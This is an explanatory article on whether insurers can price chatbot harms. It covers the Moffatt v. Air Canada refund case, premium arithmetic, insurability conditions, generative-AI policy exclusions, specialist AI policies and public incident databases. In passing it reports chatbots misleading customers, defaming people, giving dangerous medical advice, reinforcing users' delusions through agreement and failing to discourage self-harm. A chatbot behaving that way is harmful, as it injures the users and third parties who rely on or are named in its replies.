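# Can insurers price the harms caused by chatbots?

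## Chatbot harms and how insurance prices a risk

A chatbot is an AI system that converses with people in text or speech. Airlines and banks use chatbots to answer customers, people ask general assistants such as ChatGPT everyday questions, and companion apps offer conversation for its own sake. When a chatbot's reply harms someone's finances, reputation or health, that person may sue the company behind the chatbot, and the company may ask its insurer to pay.

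Insurers have not settled how to respond. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that some insurers now sell policies that name AI errors as a covered loss, others have excluded AI from their ordinary policies, and many older policies do not mention it. An insurer that wants to sell this cover needs an underwriter to decide which risks to accept, on what terms and at what price.

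### The parties and the harms

Four parties matter to the underwriter. The developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. The deployer offers a chatbot to the public, often using a model it rents from a developer. The user talks to the chatbot, and the injured person bears the loss. One party can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, and a misled customer is both user and injured person. The injured person may also be someone who has never used a chatbot, such as a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud.

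Which of them should pay is often unclear. In Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, a technology executive asks whether liability belongs to the vendor, the company using the chatbot or the user who trusted it. An insurer covers one party at a time, so its bill depends on how courts divide the blame. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that developers and deployers both need cover, for damage to their own business and for claims that other people bring against them. (The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.)

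The most obvious harm is a false statement that a customer relies on, such as a wrong price or a refund rule that does not exist. Defamation can cost far more. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. AI Overviews is a search feature, but a chatbot can produce the same statements. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has sued Google over false statements from its AI search. According to Trout and colleagues, those statements cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

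Bad medical or financial advice can harm the user directly, and bad financial advice may also lead to action by a regulator as well as a complaint from the customer. A chatbot may also encourage self-harm, or reinforce a delusion by agreeing with the user over weeks of conversation. Families have begun to bring wrongful-death suits, but Weldon quotes the law professor Eric Goldman as saying that the law had not yet settled whether internet services are liable for contributing to self-harm. A chatbot may also disclose private data, such as by giving one customer's records to another.

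All of these are behavioral risks, meaning the loss comes from what the chatbot says or fails to say. Outages and break-ins by hackers are different kinds of events, which insurers have covered for longer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A simple example of chatbot harm is the wrong refund advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that Air Canada offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the refund on November 17. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link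 to the page with this policy.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and in February 2023 an airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay, so Moffatt took a claim for C$880 to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

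With that defence rejected, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was a customer. Its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and made negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt also had to have relied on the statement reasonably. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its site over another or check one against the other. Finally, Moffatt had to have suffered damage, and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

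Lawyers still cite the Air Canada case. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, start from it when they ask whether a South African company would be liable for its chatbot. But it is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether well-drafted terms would have worked. The airline did not disclose what kind of system the chatbot was, either. Trout and colleagues describe the reply as a hallucination, a fluent falsehood that a language model makes up, but the decision does not rule out an out-of-date script.

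For an underwriter, why a chatbot gives a wrong answer matters less than how many customers it misleads. A chatbot with the wrong refund rule can repeat it to everyone who asks, while a human agent who misremembers the rule misleads only a few callers. If a thousand travellers had relied on the same wrong answer as Moffatt, the fare differences alone would have come to about C$650,000.

### From a risk to a premium

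A manufacturer usually knows what a product cost to make before selling it. An insurer sells a promise about the future and learns the cost later, sometimes years later, as Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, explain to trainee actuaries. The premium is therefore an estimate, and in outline it has two steps:

Expected claims = exposure × frequency × severity

Premium = expected claims + loading

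Exposure is the amount of risk an insurer covers, counted in a convenient unit. Home insurance uses one house insured for one year, and American workers' injury insurance usually uses each hundred dollars of payroll. Frequency is the number of claims per unit. An example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) has 814 claims on 32,458 car-years, or about 25 for every thousand cars insured for a year. Severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the average loss per unit of exposure, which *Basic Ratemaking* calls the pure premium.

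The reinsurer Gen Re, which insures other insurers, uses a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies as an example in *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*. About 2% of policyholders have an ordinary incident each year, and each incident costs $250,000 on average. The insurer should therefore expect 200 claims and $50 million in losses a year, or $5,000 per policy. The average premium is $15,000, which leaves $10,000 per policy for everything else.

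That remainder is the loading. Part of it pays for running the business and handling claims, including lawyers. A few hours of outside counsel would have cost Air Canada more than Moffatt won. Part is profit, the return on the capital an insurer must hold in case claims exceed its estimate. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, separate two uncertainties that the loading must also cover. Claims fluctuate from year to year even when the insurer has estimated the odds correctly, and the estimate itself may be wrong. For chatbots, the second is harder to budget for because insurers have so little claims experience to estimate from.

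Suppose, with invented figures, that a deployer's chatbot holds a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and each claim costs $20,000. Expected claims are $200,000 a year. If the true rate is one in 20,000, they are $1 million. A fivefold error in the rate produces a fivefold error in expected claims, and the two rates would be hard to tell apart in a small test. The unit used to measure exposure is also debatable. Trout and colleagues consider revenue a crude measure and would rather count use of the AI itself, since a large firm may have one little-used internal tool while a small firm uses a chatbot with every customer.

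Severity is also hard to estimate, because a few enormous losses can raise the average far above the typical loss. Biener and colleagues collected 994 publicly reported cyber losses. The median was $1.87 million, while the mean was $40.5 million, more than twenty times as much, and the largest single loss exceeded $13 billion. An insurer that had seen only a handful of typical cases would have set its price far too low. Known chatbot claims already range from a few hundred dollars to alleged losses in the tens of millions.

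Two terms in the policy decide how much of a loss reaches the insurer. The retention is the part the insured company pays first, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million above it, three losses would divide as follows:

| Loss | Insured company pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $812 | $812 | $0 |
| $400,000 | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

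The insurer doesn't pay a claim the size of Moffatt's, because it falls below the retention. The retention excludes small, frequent claims that cost more to process than to pay, and it gives the deployer a reason to prevent them. The limit protects the insurer from the rare disaster. Gen Re points out that an insurer can cap its payout without knowing how likely the disaster is, but needs a probability to set a rate. The insured company bears the cost of that protection, and in the last row of the table it still pays two-thirds of the loss.

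### Which risks are insurable

Some risks can be priced but are still poor ones to insure. In 1982 the economist Baruch Berliner listed conditions for a risk to be insurable, and insurance scholars still use his list. Biener and colleagues count nine conditions. Leung and colleagues shorten the list to six, and chatbots make each of the six somewhat harder to meet.

1. Losses must happen by chance. A deployer does not choose which reply will go wrong, but once it knows of a bad answer and leaves it in place, the next loss is no longer much of an accident.
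2. The insurer must be able to assess how likely a loss is and how much it will cost. This is a serious weakness for chatbots, since claims are few and the model underneath may change before the policy comes up for renewal.
3. Losses must be largely independent, so that a bad year for one customer is not a bad year for all and the average over many customers is predictable. Chatbots strain this badly, because Trout and colleagues put three providers behind more than 80% of deployments.
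4. The largest possible loss must have a bound. A limit supplies one for each policy, but a single fault could send many policies to their limits together.
5. The premium must suit both sides. A cautious insurer adds so much loading for what it does not know that a careful deployer may decide to go without.
6. The insured must not cause the loss on purpose or invite it through carelessness. Deployers decide how much to test a chatbot and what work to give it, and an insurer sees little of either.

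Leung and colleagues are more optimistic. They rate hallucination as meeting all six conditions, partly because several insurers already quote a price for it. They score reliance on a few shared models separately, and it fails on independence, bounded loss and affordable premiums. But the two risks can overlap. If an update makes a popular model invent refund rules, the model may hallucinate at every company that uses it, so an event that meets the conditions for one customer can fail them across all of an insurer's customers. A quoted price is also weak evidence that the price is right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects that if governments made many AI companies buy liability cover, insurers competing for market share and loss data would push premiums down. Leung and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the AI policies they studied has a published claims history.

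*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* includes another condition, not among the six, that a loss should be definite in time, place, amount and cause. Moffatt's loss met this condition because it had a date, a screenshot and a fare difference. A delusion that grew over months of conversation has no obvious date, and several causes besides the chatbot may have contributed to it.

The sixth condition involves two problems common to all insurance. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. For example, someone with a toothache is more likely to want dental insurance than someone with healthy teeth. If both pay the same premium, people with healthy teeth drop their cover and the premium rises for those who stay. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss, as when the owner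 of a newly insured phone stops using a case.

Deployers could behave in both ways. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI systems that act on their own, warns that high-risk users will buy high limits while low-risk users drop out if everyone is charged the same price, and that insured users may use their systems for higher-stakes work. The strength of these effects would have to be measured. In cyber insurance, the nearest precedent, Biener and colleagues found some evidence that firms were more likely to buy cover after an attack, but as of 2015 they had found no study confirming adverse selection.

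Moral hazard would make chatbots more dangerous, but a premium that fell when a deployer tested its chatbot and fixed the problems it found would counteract this. An insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell a safer chatbot from a riskier one. The two questions are therefore whether insurers can price the risk and whether pricing it would make chatbots safer.

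## Writing the cover: which chatbot losses a policy pays for

An insurer has to decide which losses it will pay for before it can price cover for a chatbot. A company that runs a chatbot usually has several liability policies already. Insurers wrote most of them without chatbots in mind, so the losses from a bad reply can be covered by one policy, several, or none.

### One reply, several policies

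Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly says yes. It names another customer who takes both, and adds that a local doctor who advises against the mix has no licence, which is false. The customer takes the two drugs and ends up in hospital. The patient, the named customer and the doctor can all sue, and the pharmacy can look to four kinds of policy:

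- General liability, a standard business policy, has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, so it could pay for the patient. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, so it could pay for the doctor.
- Professional liability, also called errors and omissions or E&O, pays for losses from negligent advice or services. The pharmacy might bring the patient's claim here instead.
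- Cyber insurance pays when private data gets out, which could help with the named customer. The insurer may object that nobody broke into anything.
- Media liability pays for defamation in published material, so it overlaps with Coverage B.

Fewer types of policy could have covered Air Canada. General liability would not have applied, because the wrong refund rule its chatbot gave did not injure or defame anyone or damage any property. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, which leaves professional liability.

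Whether a policy pays can also depend on the AI's part in the loss. Leung and colleagues point out that the two sides may disagree over whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used, was a product that failed, or was only part of the background. A chatbot that repeats an out-of-date web page could fit any of these descriptions.

When a policy mentions none of this, the result is silent coverage. The lawyer Alan Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) that older policies absorbed AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. This leads to disputes in which both sides have a reasonable case. The policyholder can argue that the policy covers bodily injury and makes no exception for chatbots, and the insurer can reply that it never charged for this risk. If the pharmacy has four policies from four insurers, each insurer also has a reason to argue that another should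 pay.

Silent coverage may be most of the cover that exists. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, is in policies that neither include nor exclude it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that they found it mainly in cyber, general liability, technology E&O and directors' and officers' policies, which cover claims against a company's managers. The estimate is rough, and a seller of AI insurance led the group that produced it, but insurers themselves admit they know little. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The survey's organisers warned that most answers rested on opinion, because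 insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, insurers found that policies written for other purposes might have to pay for hacking. Lloyd's then required its insurers to say whether their property reinsurance covered cyber losses. Insurers are now deciding whether to cover AI losses, and many have started by excluding them.

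### The ISO exclusions

Many American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office, or ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. An insurer can attach one to a policy when selling or renewing it.

| Form | Attaches to | What it removes | Pharmacy claims affected |
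|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Patient and doctor |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Doctor |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage | Patient, if the pharmacy relies on this cover |

All three use the same definition. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as any computer system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", including but not limited to text, images and code. A chatbot built on a language model clearly fits. An older chatbot that picks from answers its owner typed in does not, because it has not learned from data. Air Canada never disclosed which kind it had. If its chatbot had injured someone and its insurer had attached CG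 40 47, the airline's cover could have depended on which kind it was.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, but the forms do not specify how close the connection must be. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. With a chatbot the connection is usually more obvious, since the harmful reply is the AI's output. It is harder to judge when a human error led to the reply, such as when a pharmacist typed the wrong dose into the page the chatbot quotes.

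PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication that reprints the forms, gives two descriptions of their effect that are hard to reconcile. It says standard general liability policies never contemplated this exposure, so the exclusions clarify what insurers already meant. It also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded AI before. A policyholder whose policy lacks the exclusion can argue from the second description that if insurers needed a new form to remove the cover, the old policy presumably provided it. No leading court case has settled how to read the forms.

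The exclusions do not apply to professional liability or cyber policies, so they have little effect on a deployer whose main risk is a chatbot misquoting prices. But a companion app facing a self-harm lawsuit could lose the cover it most needs.

### How far insurers have adopted them

American insurers usually file new wording with state regulators before they use it, and they have filed these exclusions quickly. Rosanes reports a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, of 4,078 state-level records by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. These records are filings, so one insurer filing one form in forty states could account for forty of them. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same 2,369 records, so the "thousands" in its headline isn't based on a count of policies.

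Regulators have raised few objections, though the two available approval rates look very different. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings from January 1 to April 21. It also found that they had rejected less than 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. More than half of those filings had been neither approved nor rejected, and many were probably still waiting for a decision. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad language and a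 missing or inadequate definition of generative AI.

An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion may never use it. AIG, for example, has filed one but has said that it has no current plans to apply it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, does report that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on policies. Competition may slow its spread, since a business that uses AI everywhere has good reason to prefer an insurer that leaves the exclusion off. For now, a deployer can find out whether its policy has the exclusion only by reading its own renewal.

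### Insurers' own, broader exclusions

Some insurers have written exclusions that go much further than ISO's. The best known is W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which applies to professional liability, directors' and officers' and fiduciary policies. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". That would exclude losses from a chatbot that a deployer rents from someone else, as well as the Moffatt kind of loss, which the ISO forms don't exclude. Because the wording covers "alleged" use, a claimant who wrongly blames a chatbot for a human employee's mistake could give the insurer grounds to refuse cover.

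*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion, for claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. It also removes cover for defense costs, so the deployer would have to pay its own lawyers even if it defeated the claim. Dubose and Van Houten represent policyholders, and their firm advises that such wording is negotiable.

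The definitions of AI vary as much as the exclusions. In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, Gale (2025) compared several early filings and found that Berkley's definition might cover an ordinary statistical model. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content a tool produces, not the tool itself, and later withdrew the filing. Courts often read unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it, so a poorly worded exclusion may protect the insurer less than it expects.

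An insurer can also cover AI losses but limit what it pays. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes sub-limits, which cap AI losses below the policy's overall limit, and conditions that require the customer to disclose its AI use. A deployer with a $5 million policy and a $250,000 AI sub-limit is covered for chatbot losses only up to $250,000. Insuraviews expects some insurers to exclude all AI use and others to make an exception for use that the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit. Such an exception would give deployers a reason to keep records.

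### Policies that name AI

A small group of insurers and specialist agencies sells affirmative coverage. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are agencies that design and sell policies while larger insurers carry the risk. Munich Re is one of the world's largest reinsurers. The comparison below draws on CSIS, Leung and colleagues, Big “I” and Fortune (2025). Several of these summaries rely on the sellers' own marketing, and a real claim would depend on the contract wording. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

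| Product | Insured party | Trigger | Losses named | Top limit | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Companies with in-house AI; vendors through a separate warranty | Liability for a model error or agent failure | Hallucination, inaccuracy, poor performance, regulatory violations | $25 million | — |
| AIUC | AI vendors and their customers | Harm caused by an AI agent | Hallucination, data leaks, intellectual property | $50 million | Audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
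| Testudo | Companies that use vendors' AI | Claim made during the policy period | Financial loss, defamation, intellectual property, injury, property damage, data disclosure | — | No lengthy audit |
| Munich Re aiSure | Companies that guarantee their AI's performance to customers | Performance below an agreed threshold | Poor performance, including decline over time | Set for each guarantee | Agreed performance measure and regular reports |

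Munich Re's HSB business added a liability policy for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. Its terms matter because small businesses that deploy chatbots are unlikely to buy a $25 million policy or commission an audit.

The products differ most in whom they insure. Testudo planned its policy for companies that buy a customer-service chatbot, and before its launch it ruled out developers and vendors that customise a model to build a product. AXA XL, a large insurer, added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024. According to CSIS, that addition covers companies developing or deploying their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An airline that rents its chatbot could therefore be covered by Testudo's policy but not by AXA XL's addition. A company that heavily adapts a rented model might find that neither suits it.

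A policy's trigger determines which losses it covers. Munich Re and its customer agree on a measure such as the error rate, and the policy pays when the system does worse than agreed. Suppose the threshold is 2% wrong answers. If the rate rises to 3%, the policy can pay even if nobody has sued. If the rate stays at 1% but one wrong answer puts someone in hospital, the policy doesn't pay, and only a liability policy could cover the injured person's lawsuit. A deployer worried about a claim like Moffatt's would want the liability policy, while a vendor trying to reassure its customers might prefer Munich Re's guarantee.

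AIUC's best-known policy concerns ElevenLabs, a company whose voice agents answer phones for other businesses. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and that this made insurance possible for the agents its customers deploy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* likewise describes cover for the actions of customers' agents. This marketing language is compatible with two different contracts. The policy could name each customer as an insured party, or it could insure only ElevenLabs, so that a shop whose voice agent misleads a caller would have to recover its loss from ElevenLabs. The shop's claim may be worth little, because AI vendors typically cap what they owe a customer at twelve months of fees, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that CSIS cites.

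The largest claims are well above even the highest policy limits. CSIS puts one defamation claim over Google's AI Overviews at $110 million, more than twice AIUC's top limit. Developers could face even larger bills and mostly have to cover them in other ways.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six large markets. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But their answers didn't commit them to buying, and an extra 10% may not cover the expected claims. The invented deployer from the previous section has expected claims of $200,000 a year. If it now pays $100,000 for its liability policies, another 10% brings in $10,000, a twentieth of what the insurer would expect to pay out.

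### What the Leung matrix measures

Leung and colleagues conducted the widest survey of the market, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products in a matrix of 1,430 pairs. Of the products, 14 offer affirmative coverage, six are existing types of policy such as cyber and media liability, and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each pair as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they could not agree.

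| Code | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | — |

If an insurer's product page named hallucination, the coders marked hallucination as affirmative, even though the contract might narrow that promise or take it back. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound, and it does not support the conclusion that insurers cover about half of AI risk. A study that required policy wording as evidence would produce a lower count.

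The exclusions, by contrast, may be undercounted. Berkley's absolute exclusion accounts for 39 excluded pairs and the ISO forms for only three, because the coders counted only the threats that the ISO wording directly captures. On a broad reading of "arising out of", the ISO forms would exclude many more. The matrix also gives every product equal weight, so a specialist policy with a handful of customers counts as much as a form that any American insurer can adopt. And it has no column for ordinary general liability policies without an exclusion, which provide much of the silent coverage.

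The matrix still shows which risks insurers are willing to advertise cover for. Eight products advertise cover for hallucination, among the most for any threat. None advertises cover for employees' use of AI tools without permission, so a company whose staff answer customers with an unapproved chatbot will struggle to find cover. But advertising is a poor guide to what goes wrong. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, the researchers found none involving model drift, a gradual decline in performance, although seven products advertise cover for it.

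### Deciding what counts as a failure

An insurer writing a new policy has to define the event that it pays for. Defining it as "AI error" would leave out harmful replies that contain no error. For example, a companion app that agrees with a user's delusion for weeks may never state a checkable falsehood. For financial loss, Testudo's planned wording referred to negligent acts, errors, omissions and misstatements. For bodily injury, it referred to reliance on AI outputs or "interaction with" them, which could include the companion app. The bodily injury wording is broader, so it covers more of what chatbots do but makes the number of claims harder to predict.

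Professional and cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury on the assumption that general liability insurance will pay for it. But general liability won't pay either once the insurer attaches CG 40 47. The pharmacy's patient could then have a valid claim that no ordinary policy covers. A new policy can fill this gap only if it expressly covers bodily injury, and its insurer then takes on wrongful-death suits as well as minor ones.

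Insurers also choose whether the date of the harm or the date of the claim determines which policy pays. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, however late the lawsuit arrives. A claims-made policy pays for claims that arrive during the policy year, usually with a limit on how far back the harm can go. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives its bad advice in November 2026 and the patient sues in March 2028, the pharmacy would need an occurrence policy from 2026 or a claims-made policy from 2028 to be covered. Testudo chose claims-made. That suits an insurer with little experience, because the insurer knows soon after the year ends how many claims it has and can raise its price before many more arrive. It also avoids having to date a harm that built up over months of conversation. The deployer takes on the risk that the insurer will refuse to renew before the patient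 sues.

Fines are harder to insure because some jurisdictions forbid insuring them. Armilla advertises cover for regulatory violations, and AXA XL's addition covers violations of the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Such cover could pay the fine itself, or only the lawyers who respond to the regulator. Legal costs are much easier to insure, so a deployer should check which of the two its policy covers.

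Liability policies also exclude harm that the insured causes on purpose. Deployers rarely intend a chatbot's harmful replies, but an insurer could try to use this exclusion when a deployer knows about a bad reply and doesn't correct it. A policy could settle this in advance by giving the deployer a fixed time, perhaps a week, to correct a reply after the first complaint. It should also separate the deployer's intent from a user's, because deployers will want cover when a user deliberately tricks a chatbot into defaming someone.

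### A thousand replies: one loss or many?

The last choice, how to count a repeated mistake, can affect the payout more than any of the others. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing about professional liability and generative AI, note that an insurer could treat repeated errors as one claim, with a single limit and a single deductible (the retention), or as many claims. The count depends on the policy's aggregation clause, which sets out when related losses count as one.

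Take the policy from the previous section, with a retention of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million, both applying to each loss, and no separate cap for the year. A thousand customers lose the same amount:

| Each customer loses | Counted as | Insured company pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $812 | 1,000 losses | $812,000 | $0 |
| $812 | One loss | $25,000 | $787,000 |
| $30,000 | 1,000 losses | $25,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
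| $30,000 | One loss | $29,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

When losses are small, the deployer wants them combined, because none of them reaches the retention separately. When losses are larger, the deployer wants them kept separate, because combined losses share one limit. The insurer wants the opposite in each case, so neither side can know before the loss which reading it will prefer. An annual cap would limit the payout in the third row but would not help the deployer in the first.

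The clause also has to define which replies are related. If related replies must contain the same wrong statement, a thousand replies giving the same wrong refund rule are clearly one loss. If they only need to share a cause, a faulty model update could combine a wrong refund, a defamatory answer and bad medical advice into a single loss with a single limit. The narrower test is probably better for a typical deployer, whose most likely failure is an inexpensive mistake repeated many times. It gives the deployer useful cover for the refund mistake without making unrelated victims share one limit because the same update affected them all.

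## Reading the record of incidents and lawsuits

Once an insurer has decided which losses to cover, it needs to know how often they happen and what they cost. A car insurer can estimate both from its own past claims, but a chatbot insurer has hardly any, so it has to rely on news reports, company disclosures and court filings that were written for other purposes.

### What a useful loss record contains

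A good loss history gives the number of claims, the amount of exposure that produced them and the cost of each one. Self-driving cars show how misleading the number of claims can be without the exposure. The American road-safety regulator requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mileage grew faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.4. An insurer that saw only the crash counts might have raised its price per mile when the record supported a cut. The record also omits the cost of each crash, and the mileage is an estimate from trade-association figures and company announcements.

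Chatbots have no equivalent of the crash reports. Trout and colleagues say a full record of an AI incident would include the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the cause, and evidence such as redacted transcripts. The version matters because developers often replace their models. If nobody recorded which model gave a harmful reply in 2024, an underwriter can't tell whether a customer still uses it.

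Deployers and developers hold detailed logs of their own failures but have little reason to publish them. Insurers could pool their claims data, as Trout and colleagues want them to, but in new lines of business they have usually kept it to themselves as a pricing advantage. Some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

The law does little to fill this gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws would require a company to report that its chatbot misquoted a refund rule.

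### Two public databases of incidents

The best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both rely mainly on news stories. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database and human editors sort them, while the OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

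The OECD's total is larger partly because of how it processes the news. Its software looks for related articles within a four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit that follows months later and a feature article the next year can be counted as three incidents. The AI Incident Database can undercount, because its editors sometimes put several events under one title. It also accepts an "alleged harm or near harm", so an entry shows that someone made an allegation but doesn't establish that the chatbot caused anything.

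Most failures never reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half of all incidents dropped out at each stage, only one in 64 would remain. In reality, some incidents are much more likely to drop out than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will probably get in. If a customer overpays by $50 and never learns that the chatbot was wrong, the incident drops out at the first stage.

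Leaving a single $50 mistake out of the databases has little effect on an insurer's estimate, because the loss falls far below any likely retention. But if a policy counts repeated mistakes as one loss, a thousand small errors that the press didn't cover can produce a large claim. The databases also miss expensive disputes that companies settled before reporters heard of them. Neither database routinely gives dollar costs or the number of people using the system, so an underwriter can't calculate frequency or severity from them.

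### Sorting incidents with a language model

Mengesha and colleagues tried to get more information from these databases by starting with a narrow question. For chatbots, they asked in how many conversations a year an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. They then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check the title, description and named parties of each entry in the AI Incident Database for the right subject and the right kind of harm, and to estimate the lowest and highest number of harms the entry described. They counted an entry that met both tests as a full match.

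To check the model's labels, four people labelled a sample of chatbot entries. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judgment on chatbot entries | Average agreement between people | Average agreement between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
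| Right kind of harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although everyone struggled to decide whether an entry had the right subject. One person matched the model perfectly on the first judgment, and the researchers suspect this rater may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, the average agreement between the model and people would be about 0.75, still above the figure for agreement among people. The test used one model, run once, on a small sample. It suggests that an insurer could use a cheap model to sort thousands of reports, but sorting would not uncover incidents that nobody reported.

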